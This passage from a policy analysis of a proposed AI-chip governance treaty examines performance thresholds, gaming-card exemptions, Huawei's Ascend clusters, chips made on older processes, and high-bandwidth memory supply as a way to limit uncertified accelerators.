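| One in each package, one package on a board | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Measuring per board catches the most hardware, but that includes ordinary equipment. A video server with eight modest processors, each with a TPP of 700, would total 5,600. A server maker could also avoid the test fairly easily by splitting the chips between two boards connected by cables. Splitting a package would sacrifice much more performance, because data moves far faster between dies in the same package than between packages.

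Measuring per package is probably the best main test, with a board test only for chips that have fast connections to one another. But if the mandate applies to the logic die, the foundry would have to ask the designer how many dies will go into each package, then rely on the packaging house to confirm the answer.

### Should gaming cards be exempt?

Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could probably exempt consumer chips, even though the best gaming cards are not dramatically slower than data-centre accelerators and may offer better value. They would require governments to make reasonable efforts to limit how useful the cards are in large systems and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them.

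Aarne and Petrie expect this to work for several reasons. They doubt that there are enough gaming cards to supply a very large secret cluster, and a buyer who took a big share would be noticed. Inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Large companies already avoid gaming cards in data centres, partly for legal and partly for practical reasons. Aarne and Petrie also think training a leading model across many home computers will probably never be feasible.

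One proposal is a small tax on fast networking or on the ability to run arbitrary software, to make gaming cards less useful in clusters. Games consoles already restrict what their owners can run. Nvidia's recent gaming cards also lack the fast direct links of an H100, so they suit inference much better than large training runs. A regulator could revive the connection-speed test from 2022 and exempt only cards with slow links.

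The strongest evidence against the exemption is the reported demand from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards. If each card has a TPP just under 4,800, the orders total up to 900,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026. Nvidia may not be able to fill the orders, but large companies clearly will buy such cards in bulk when they cannot get better ones.

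A treaty could cover workstation cards and exempt gaming cards. But the two often use the same dies, and a company that was refused workstation cards could buy gaming cards instead. The protection against stockpiling is also weakest against governments, which could order distributors to falsify their sales records.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that putting the feature in powerful consumer chips would achieve much, even if small amounts of computing power turned out to be dangerous, because nobody could recall the millions of cards already in people's homes. That is a good argument against acting late, but it could equally support acting early, before more are sold. The burden would be considerable, since a licence scheme would have to work for millions of people who just want to play games, some of them without a reliable internet connection.

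A mandate could copy the compromise BIS uses for gaming cards. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter selling gaming cards with a TPP above 4,800 to China can notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection, instead of applying for a licence. A treaty could exempt cards sold singly and require similar notice for any order above, say, 1,000 cards. The regulator would then learn of an order for 3 million before the first card shipped.

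### Who would move the line

Any fixed performance threshold goes out of date as chips improve. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300 and its successor has 6,700, so a threshold that once covered only data-centre chips would in time cover the chips in ordinary gaming computers. Better algorithms also let developers do more with chips below the threshold. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help whoever has the most computing power, so a treaty should keep pace with the frontier instead of focusing on a fixed level of capability.

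In the United States, BIS can change the thresholds on its own, and it took a year to respond to the A800 and H800. Aarne and Petrie propose that, under a treaty, the international body would monitor the technology and member states would agree on changes to the thresholds by some form of consensus. The body could also adjust how large clusters without the feature may be, depending on how well inspections are working.

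The United States and China would have opposite interests in where the line goes. A line at a TPP of 10,000 would cover the H100 and exempt the Ascend 950, which accounts for more than half of Huawei's expected output in 2026. A line at 13,000 would also exempt the 910C, which has a TPP of about 12,000 based on its advertised speed, and no Ascend would need the feature. Chinese negotiators could present such a line as a reasonable focus on the most powerful chips.

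If the two sides could not agree on a change, the old line would presumably stay in force, and both would face growing complaints from makers of ordinary chips. Either side could then apply its own line at its own plants, and the size of the largest uncovered cluster would depend on the looser line.

Setting two thresholds might make disagreement less damaging. Aarne and Petrie think governments could require registration of data-centre chips at a comparatively low performance threshold, because a register costs little and would make it easier to extend oversight later. The requirement to build in the feature could start at a higher threshold. If registration started at 1,600 and the feature requirement at 10,000, SMIC could still make Ascend 950s without the feature, but inspectors would know how many there were and who owned them.

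## Whether older processes and many-chip systems can make up the difference

A mandate that covered only the fastest chips or the most advanced foundries would miss much of what it needs to control if people can wire together enough slower chips to do the work of a frontier system. How far the mandate must extend to older processes depends on how many slower chips the job takes, how much power they use, and whether they can train a large model without constant breakdowns.

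### What a chip loses on an older process

An older process fits fewer transistors on each square millimetre, so a die of the same size has fewer arithmetic units. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre and that TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, fits 224 million. A 14-nanometre process fits roughly 30 million. At that density, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would cover about 2,700 square millimetres, more than three times the area of the largest die a lithography machine can print.

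Larger transistors also take more energy to switch, and signals travel along longer wires. The designer can slow the chip down to keep it cool or accept a higher power bill.

Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, a much bigger gap than transistor density can explain. The B300 has about twice as much logic silicon, and Epoch also points to the design of its arithmetic units, its clock speed and its power supply. Huawei could therefore close some of the gap without a better manufacturing process.

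### How many slower chips it takes

Linking chips adds up their arithmetic and their memory. It cannot make each operation use less energy, and the chips lose time waiting for data from one another. The number needed for a given job is:

chips needed = target throughput ÷ (throughput per chip × scaling efficiency)

Scaling efficiency is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful work once they are connected. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a measured 30.0% when training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before Huawei's engineers improved the software.

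Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The table takes its speed and power figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The target is 40,000 petaflops of useful work, which is what 100,000 H100s would deliver at 40% efficiency, the rate assumed for Nvidia.

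| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 16-bit speed | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops |
| Speed per chip | 2.5 petaflops | 0.78 petaflops |
| Power per system | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Scaling efficiency | 40% | 30% |
| Chips needed | 40,000 | 171,000 |
| Systems needed | 556 | 444 |
| Total power | 81 MW | 248 MW |
| Cost of the chips | $1.6 billion | $3.4 billion |

Huawei would need more than four times as many chips, three times the power and twice the money. The cost comparison is rough because it uses Epoch's assumed prices for slightly newer chips, $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT.

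The Huawei column depends heavily on the efficiency figure. At 18.9%, the job would take 271,000 chips and 394 megawatts. Huawei appears to have measured the 30% on the older 910B, and the 910C's faster links might raise it. But the measurement covered 6,000 chips, and efficiency usually falls as a cluster grows.

Electricity would not stop a determined government. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 167 megawatts would cost about $90 million a year, which is small compared with the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis argues that chips, not power, limit China, which since 2011 has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole US grid.

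Breakdowns are a more serious problem. If each accelerator fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 40,000 would have a failure about every hour, and one of 171,000 would have one every 15 minutes. Each CloudMatrix also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, the parts that turn electrical signals into light, so 444 CloudMatrix systems would need about 3 million. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 and dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

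To match the frontier, Huawei would also need a growing number of chips for each one of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, and the first Ascend to approach the speed of Nvidia's 2024 B200 is due in late 2028. This widening gap matters less if a treaty bans training above a fixed amount of computation, because the number of Ascends needed for that amount will not rise.

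### Huawei's linked systems

Huawei calls these linked systems super-nodes. In September 2026 it claimed that more than 1,000 910C super-nodes were in use and that the newer 950 super-nodes had entered large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each 910C super-node has all 384 chips, together they hold more than 384,000 accelerators.

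The full-sized 950 super-node connects 8,192 chips, equivalent on paper to about 4,100 H100s. Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, slightly more than a Blackwell chip can send inside its rack. But all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can use their full speed at once, while Huawei's network has several layers, and traffic between distant chips has to share the upper ones. There are 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system. Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, so outsiders cannot work out how well the system would handle a large training run.

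The Straits Times reports that Huawei's linking technology will soon allow still larger clusters, of up to 100,000 Ascends. A cluster of that size would equal about 50,000 H100s if built with 950s, or about 100,000 if built with 960s, which are due in early 2027 and which Huawei says will be twice as fast. The Horinger data centre already holds more than 100,000 Ascends, so the advance would be faster data exchange between chips.

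Most published results for running finished models come from Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports Huawei's claim that, for each trillion operations per second of rated speed, the CloudMatrix reads 4.45 prompt tokens (word fragments) and writes 1.29 answer tokens per second. Huawei considers this more efficient than SGLang software on Nvidia hardware. But because the measure divides by rated speed, a slower chip can score higher while producing fewer tokens.

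Software remains a handicap. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend accelerators, examines vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The Ascend version rewrites large parts of the original and supports only some of its features, and the supported set varies by release.

### Models trained on Chinese accelerators

Pre-training, when a model learns from trillions of tokens, usually takes most of the computing power, and post-training then refines the model. A chip's success at post-training, or at serving the finished model to users, is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a frontier training run.

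DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is among the weaker evidence because, TechRadar reports, it relied on Chinese chips only to run the finished model. James (2026), citing the Shenzhen government, reports that a Huawei-led team later claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 910Cs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a smaller job that post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 910Cs for 800 steps without a skipped step or a numerical failure.

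Other developers claim to have done the pre-training on Chinese chips too.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascends | Technical paper with measured efficiency |
| TeleChat3, 105 billion | China Telecom | Ascend 910Bs | Company statement |
| Xing 4, 285 billion | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Technical paper |
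| LongCat-2.0, 1.6 trillion | Meituan | More than 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Company statement |
| GLM-Image, an image generator | Zhipu | Ascend servers | Company statement |
| GLM-5, 744 billion | Zhipu | Ascends | Second-hand report, unconfirmed |

LongCat-2.0 is the most important case. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan, a delivery company, trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Park (2026), in *Meituan’s LongCat-2.0 Was Trained Entirely on Chinese Chips*, identifies the chips as Ascends. Meituan's own description, as relayed in XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, mentions only "AI ASIC superpods". (An ASIC is a chip for one kind of work.)

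If the claim is true, LongCat-2.0 almost certainly exceeded the 10^24 operations that the MIRI draft treaty would allow. Training takes roughly six operations per token for every parameter the model uses on that token. With 35 trillion tokens, the run would pass the limit if the model used 5 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. TeleChat3 used 4.7 billion on 15 trillion tokens, according to RCR Wireless News' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026). That comes to about 4 × 10^23 operations, which the treaty would have allowed.

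Developers disclose little about what went wrong, and they have an obvious reason to announce successes and keep quiet about failures. According to XYZ Labs, Meituan claims that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and never had a jump in error that it couldn't recover from. China Telecom has not shared failure rates or efficiency for TeleChat3. The clearest public failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascends.

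China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes the 910C as strong at multiplying matrices but relatively weak in memory speed and in the simpler arithmetic between those multiplications. To suit the chip, the engineers used 45 wide layers in the model instead of 60 narrower ones, which raised training throughput by about 10%. They gained another 16.1% by no longer passing data through groups of chips in successive stages. Some of the larger gains, including one of 4.68 times in reading prompts, come from simulations that the paper warns may be optimistic. Huawei's simulation of Pangu's training was also optimistic, predicting 15.5 seconds for a step that took 17.2.

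It is also unclear how much of this training ran on dies made in China. According to SemiAnalysis, every 910B and 910C that outsiders had acquired as of April 2025 contained TSMC dies. The Ascend results may therefore show only that Huawei's design works on a 7-nanometre process. For a mandate, it hardly matters who made the dies, since SMIC's N+3 process is denser than the TSMC process used for them.

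Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia. In June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training, and The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek and its peers still largely trained on Nvidia chips. Yet Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, found that a growing number of laboratories were experimenting with moving earlier stages of training to Chinese chips. The preference for Nvidia is good evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips are harder to use, but not that they are unusable. A treaty should assume that a Chinese cluster of 50,000 accelerators can train a large model.

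### Stacked memory on 14-nanometre logic

Some Chinese engineers want to use even older processes, which SMIC can run without its most difficult lithography. In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and a senior figure in China's semiconductor association, proposed bonding 18-nanometre memory directly on top of 14-nanometre logic. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* translates his speech, in which he claimed performance comparable to Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips, with 85% less energy and 57% of the cost of conventional designs.

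Stacking memory on top of the logic die helps because thousands of short copper connections can then cover the die's whole face, whereas an ordinary accelerator exchanges data with its memory through the die's edges. TrendForce says the aim is to reduce data movement. Stacking would help most with serving models, where chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. It would help less with training, which Huawei's Pangu engineers found depends more on arithmetic, because stacked memory adds no arithmetic units.

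Wei's speech contains no measurements. Tom's Hardware calls the chip hypothetical and sees no evidence that it exists. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the only figure for its speed, 120 trillion operations a second. If these are 16-bit operations, the chip would have about an eighth of the H100's arithmetic speed.

That speed is believable because Nvidia reached it in 2017. Its V100, made on a TSMC process only slightly better than 16 nanometres, did 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. At 30% efficiency, the 40,000-petaflop target would take about 1.07 million such chips, which would use over 500 megawatts with their servers. But if 60 dies fit on a wafer and half of them worked, a foundry could make enough dies in a year with only 3,000 wafers a month.

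Connecting a million chips would probably reduce efficiency to well below 30%, and each chip would still need memory. A cluster of 100,000 chips is more realistic, and on these figures it could do 10^24 operations in about three days. American export thresholds would not cover its chips either, because a V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, which puts it below both tiers.

### LogicFolding

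Huawei plans to stack logic on logic using a technique called LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face. Some signals then travel a short vertical distance instead of crossing the die. For its 2026 Kirin phone chip, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher top clock speed.

Those are the company's own numbers. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes the gains as theoretical and laboratory results that would have to be confirmed in ordinary phone use. Fortune (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it made 381 chips in six years under its "Tau Scaling Law", but that law is a general principle of cutting delays, so the chips did not necessarily all have folded logic.

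According to TechSoda, Huawei's target of a 1.4-nanometre equivalent by 2031 would match a 1.4-nanometre process only in the number of transistors above each square millimetre. The transistors themselves would still be made on a 7- or 5-nanometre process. Inside Retail reports that Jensen Huang called LogicFolding a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which he said had stacked dies for almost ten years.

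A folded Ascend is not due until 2030. Epoch estimates that if phone-sized dies have a 70% yield, half of two-die stacks that size would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid much of that waste. Heat is harder to deal with, since a phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend gives off hundreds.

Even if LogicFolding succeeds, it will add less to China's total computing power than the density figures suggest. Two layers use two dies' worth of wafer, so a wafer yields no more transistors than before. The gains would come from lower power, faster clocks and less time spent moving data between packages.

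### Which processes to include

A mandate has to cover at least 7-nanometre processes, since chips of that class appear able to train models with over a trillion parameters. That means covering TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Hua Hong, Huawei's own plants, eventually Rapidus, and SMIC, which was expanding its advanced capacity in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. LogicFolding uses the same SMIC dies, so it adds no logic foundries, but inspectors would need to visit the lines that bond the dies. Export controls help little with bonding because they leave most of the necessary tools unrestricted.

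A treaty meant to stop secret training should also cover chips made on 16 and 14 nanometre processes, where the American due-diligence rule already starts. This would bring in GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC, plus older plants belonging to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, perhaps ten more plants in all. Adding two companies is well worth it to prevent secret training on V100-class chips, but the treaty would also have to lower its performance threshold below a TPP of 2,000 or apply the threshold to a cluster's combined performance.

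Extending the mandate to 28-nanometre processes would add dozens of plants that mostly make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Google made its first AI accelerator on such a process in 2015, but that chip could only run models that had already been trained. Negotiators could reasonably exempt these plants from the mandate and ask them instead to report any order for large dies that a customer intends to bond to memory.

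## Whether memory supply can hold back uncertified accelerators

SMIC can already make far more logic dies than Huawei can turn into accelerators, because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to put beside them. Three companies outside China make almost all of the world's HBM. Governments that cannot get a governance feature into SMIC's dies might therefore still be able to limit how many of those dies become accelerators.

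### Why accelerators need stacked memory

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the accelerator has to read the parts of the model it is using. If those parts fill 80 gigabytes, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has HBM and reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, could read them 50 times a second. The Ascend 950PR has the same logic dies but slower memory. It reads 1,600 gigabytes a second, so it could read them only 20 times a second.

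HBM is fast because each stack has many connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that now brings in most HBM revenue, has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second. That is about 1.2 terabytes a second in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

To make a stack, a memory company grinds its dies to a few hundredths of a millimetre, runs thousands of vertical wires through them and bonds eight or twelve on top of one another. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds 97% of the time, 78% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 69% of twelve-layer ones do. The stack also has to shed its heat next to a processor that uses hundreds of watts.

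SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The same three companies lead the market for DRAM, the memory that is stacked to make HBM, and have had years to improve their stacking. CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, is fourth in that market but has only begun to make HBM.

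### Selling HBM only to certified packagers

Under the proposed backstop, the three companies would sell HBM only to certified packaging houses. A front company that got a die past TSMC's checks would then struggle to finish its accelerator, because an uncertified packager would have no HBM to mount beside the die.

Inspectors could then check a packager's reports against the memory stacks it received as well as the dies. An Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so a packager that received 800,000 of them should have produced about 100,000 accelerators, plus some scrap. The rule would have to apply to distributors as well as the three manufacturers, since a distributor could resell the stacks to anyone.

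Withholding HBM from uncertified packagers would work well in countries where packagers have no other source of it. In China it would work only as long as CXMT's output stayed small, because CXMT would have no reason to turn away Chinese packagers.

### The American controls of December 2024

The United States already restricts HBM exports, but by destination rather than by whether the buyer is certified. In a rule that took effect on 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) added HBM to its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS did this by expanding 3A090, the export category that covers AI accelerators, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

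The control applies to any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. A typical stack of HBM2E, an older generation, moves about 410 gigabytes a second on roughly 110 square millimetres, or 3.7 per square millimetre. The rule therefore covers HBM2E, although Patel and colleagues describe it as covering only more advanced memory. Chinese buyers also seem to have thought it covered HBM2E, since they stockpiled mostly HBM2E before the deadline.

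SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, but BIS can still control their HBM through its foreign direct product rules, which cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology. HBM came under the existing rule for advanced computing when BIS added it to category 3A090. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes that BIS created two more of these rules at the same time, both for chipmaking equipment.

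The equipment controls make it harder for China to produce its own HBM. They restrict what suppliers can send to plants that make "advanced-node" chips, a category that includes DRAM with memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres (Holland & Knight, 2024).

The rule includes a licence exception for certain less advanced stacks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS License Type C71* (2024), and companies had until 31 December to comply with most of the provisions. The HBM control stops applying once a packager has joined the stacks to a processor. Whether the finished part needs a licence then depends on the thresholds for processors, which is why Nvidia could keep selling the H20, with its HBM, in China until April 2025.

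BIS made few changes in this area in November 2026. Morrison Foerster report that BIS's new control on data centres leaves out HBM, which makes sense because data centres buy finished accelerators. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

### Evidence that memory is the limit now

Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production, so it forecasts that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers, Huawei's output would be about 3% of Nvidia's.

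Patel and colleagues also concluded in September 2025 that memory was the bottleneck. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for about 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but Huawei had too little HBM to use them all. They thought that with unlimited memory Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. The higher figure looks optimistic. If 26% of SMIC's dies work, 5 million 910Cs would take about 40,000 wafers a month, or two thirds of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC.

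These two analyses are not fully independent, because Epoch's estimates of CXMT's production start from SemiAnalysis's figures. The actions of the Chinese government and chip designers, which have money at stake, are better confirmation. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked American officials during trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs hampered their plans to expand production.

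The price rises alone are weak evidence that export controls are working, because memory is scarce everywhere. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory planned for next year's flagship accelerator.

### How many accelerators Chinese memory allows

The number of accelerators that a given supply of HBM can support is:

accelerators = stacks available × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

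Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so with no losses that is enough for 250,000 accelerators, the bottom of their forecast range. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch assumes, it is enough for 200,000. The newer 950DT needs only four stacks, so at the same yield the same supply would be enough for 400,000.

Epoch's estimate of 240,000 accelerators from Chinese HBM is close to Patel and colleagues' estimate, but the two describe different chips. Epoch's figure is for the 950DT, and that many would need 1.2 million stacks of HBM. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the HBM from XMC, a Chinese memory maker that produces a tenth as much as CXMT. CXMT would therefore make about 1.4 million stacks, well below the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected.

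How far memory supply can hold back uncertified accelerators in later years depends on how quickly CXMT expands and how many of its stacks work. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix.

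The table assumes steady expansion between those dates and, like Epoch, a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. It also assumes that a wafer holds 550 memory dies, a stack uses eight of them, and every stack goes into a 950DT, which is half as fast as an H100. The yields after 2026 are guesses.

| Year | Wafers used | Yield | Stacks | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
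|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 106,000 | 20–30% | 1.5–2.2 million | 290,000–440,000 | 150,000–220,000 |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 25–50% | 6.6–13 million | 1.3–2.6 million | 0.7–1.3 million |
| 2028 | 726,000 | 30–70% | 15–35 million | 3–7 million | 1.5–3.5 million |

The range for 2026 is close to the two published estimates. For 2028, Epoch expects Huawei to get 65% of CXMT's stacks. In the low case, that share would support just under 1 million H100-equivalents. This is also Epoch's forecast for Huawei, although Epoch expects better yields and newer Ascends that carry more memory.

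In the high case for 2028, SMIC would need to use about 40,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies, half of the advanced capacity forecast for 2027. Memory might then no longer be the tighter limit.

Under a complete ban on foreign HBM, Beijing would still have enough memory for a cluster larger than O'Gara and colleagues' example if it took the whole remaining supply for a single project. This holds even on the low figure for 2026.

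### The stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls took effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western accelerator makers, so it had good reason to sell to China while it could.

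The stacks from that month were enough for about 700,000 910Cs after packaging losses, or 420,000 H100-equivalents at DeepSeek's estimate of the chip's speed. A memory rule for a governance mandate would have to avoid the same mistake, because customers outside the mandate could buy several years' supply if negotiators gave HBM makers a year's notice. The three companies could instead agree to hold sales to uncertified packagers at their previous level from the day negotiations became public.

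Epoch estimates that the stockpile remaining at the start of 2026 could support 280,000 910Cs and expects it to run out during the year. The American controls should therefore limit Huawei much more in 2027 than they did in 2025, unless other sources replace the stockpile.

### Smuggled stacks

Patel and colleagues reported that after the controls took effect, Samsung's HBM still reached China attached to chips that did not work. They accused two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, of supplying these chips. By September 2025 they believed the trade had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal after the scheme was exposed.

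Epoch treats unusual rises in the same companies' revenue as a sign of smuggling, and estimates that smuggled memory will support about 80,000 950DTs in 2026. It calls this estimate highly speculative. In October, sources told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers were still seeking HBM through unofficial channels, at up to several times the normal price.

Higher memory prices probably won't hold back uncertified accelerators. Epoch assumes that memory costs $15 a gigabyte, which puts the memory for a 96-gigabyte 950DT at about $1,800, including losses in packaging. At three times that price, it would cost $5,400, still well below the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for the finished accelerator.

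Epoch concludes that smuggling could not make Huawei competitive with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. But a treaty meant to prevent secret training runs would have to cover much smaller quantities. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 1 million smuggled memory stacks, costing $360 million at the normal price and roughly $1.1 billion at triple that. A government could easily afford this but would find it harder to obtain so many stacks unnoticed.

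### CXMT and Huawei's own memory

According to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*, CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by the end of August 2026 and plans to expand in 2027. Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon are testing the memory and could use it in products next year. By late October CXMT expected to start limited production within two months, even though most of its stacks were failing.

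ANI's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers* reports that people familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. An analyst at Counterpoint called CXMT's HBM capability "unproven at scale". But the company raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed its shares in July, and it already starts more than 250,000 DRAM wafers a month. Its HBM output in the next few years depends more on converting existing DRAM lines than on building new ones.

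Export controls slow the conversion but have gaps. Patel and colleagues say CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected to be added to the Entity List, and it was still not on the list in September 2025. The controls cover the American company Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical wires, but not those of its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron. Restrictions on newer Korean bonding machines matter less, because CXMT can run older ones more slowly. The packagers JCET and Tongfu are also developing the stacking steps, so controls on CXMT alone would miss part of the work.

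The controls also help CXMT in one respect. Its HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign versions and perform worse, so few customers would buy it in an open market. Because Chinese designers cannot legally buy better HBM, CXMT can sell expensive stacks while its engineers learn to make them properly. A rule limiting HBM to certified packagers would have the same effect.

Huawei is also developing its own memory, a design it calls HiZQ 2.0, for the 950DT, which is due in the last quarter of 2026. Epoch expects the stacks to come from CXMT and XMC or from smugglers, so Huawei's design does not imply a separate supply. By the end of 2028, Huawei plans an accelerator whose memory is 3.6 times as fast as the 950DT's. Epoch takes this as a sign that Huawei expects its suppliers to make memory somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by then, while the Korean companies are already making HBM4.

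### Accelerators with slower memory

Huawei can also avoid HBM altogether. Epoch thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PRs planned for 2026 would provide 43% of Huawei's computing power that year, and a rule on HBM would not affect any of them.

Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which takes more arithmetic and less memory traffic than writing answers. As Patel and colleagues point out among their objections, the 950PR's slower memory is a handicap for modern reinforcement learning, because the model has to write large numbers of attempts. But Huawei could reduce the handicap by using 950PRs to read prompts and saving its HBM for the 950DTs that write the answers.

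Slower memory probably does less harm to pre-training, which depends more on arithmetic speed. A treaty aimed at secret pre-training runs should therefore not treat the 950PR as harmless. Negotiators also could not close the gap by adding LPDDR to the rule, because they would then have to police the memory in every phone.

Epoch sees no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that later Ascend chips will use slower memory. But Huawei could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce, and better algorithms could reduce the need for fast memory.

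### How long the limit would last

Restricting HBM reduces the number of uncertified accelerators but does not add governance features to any of them. An Ascend with CXMT memory would send no usage reports and need no licence, whether Huawei made 200,000 or 2 million.

The memory limit should be strongest in 2027, after the stockpile runs out and before CXMT has expanded much. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese production, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. From then on, it expects the speed of Huawei's chips to be a larger part of the problem. The memory limit would be weakening by the time the logic-die mandate it is meant to support took full effect. On Petrie and Aarne's figures, if the mandate started at the end of 2026, compliant chips would not have replaced older accelerators before autumn 2030.

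HBM is therefore more useful as leverage over the next two or three years than as a permanent barrier. The United States and South Korea could offer HBM to Chinese packagers that accepted certification and built the feature into their accelerators. The packagers would also have to account for the stacks they get from CXMT. Otherwise, they could put Korean memory in certified accelerators and Chinese memory in uncertified ones. Beijing has already asked for access to HBM, so the offer would have some value to it now, but less as CXMT's yields improve.

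## Whether the circuitry can be left out of a design and the chip made elsewhere

Scarce memory limits how many uncertified accelerators a country can finish, whoever designed them. A separate worry is that someone could evade the mandate by taking the design files for a certified chip, removing the governance feature, and ordering the chip from a plant that does not check for it.

Huawei would not need to remove the circuitry, because it owns the Ascend design and never included the feature. The circuitry in Nvidia's chips has no effect on an Ascend, however well Nvidia designs it.

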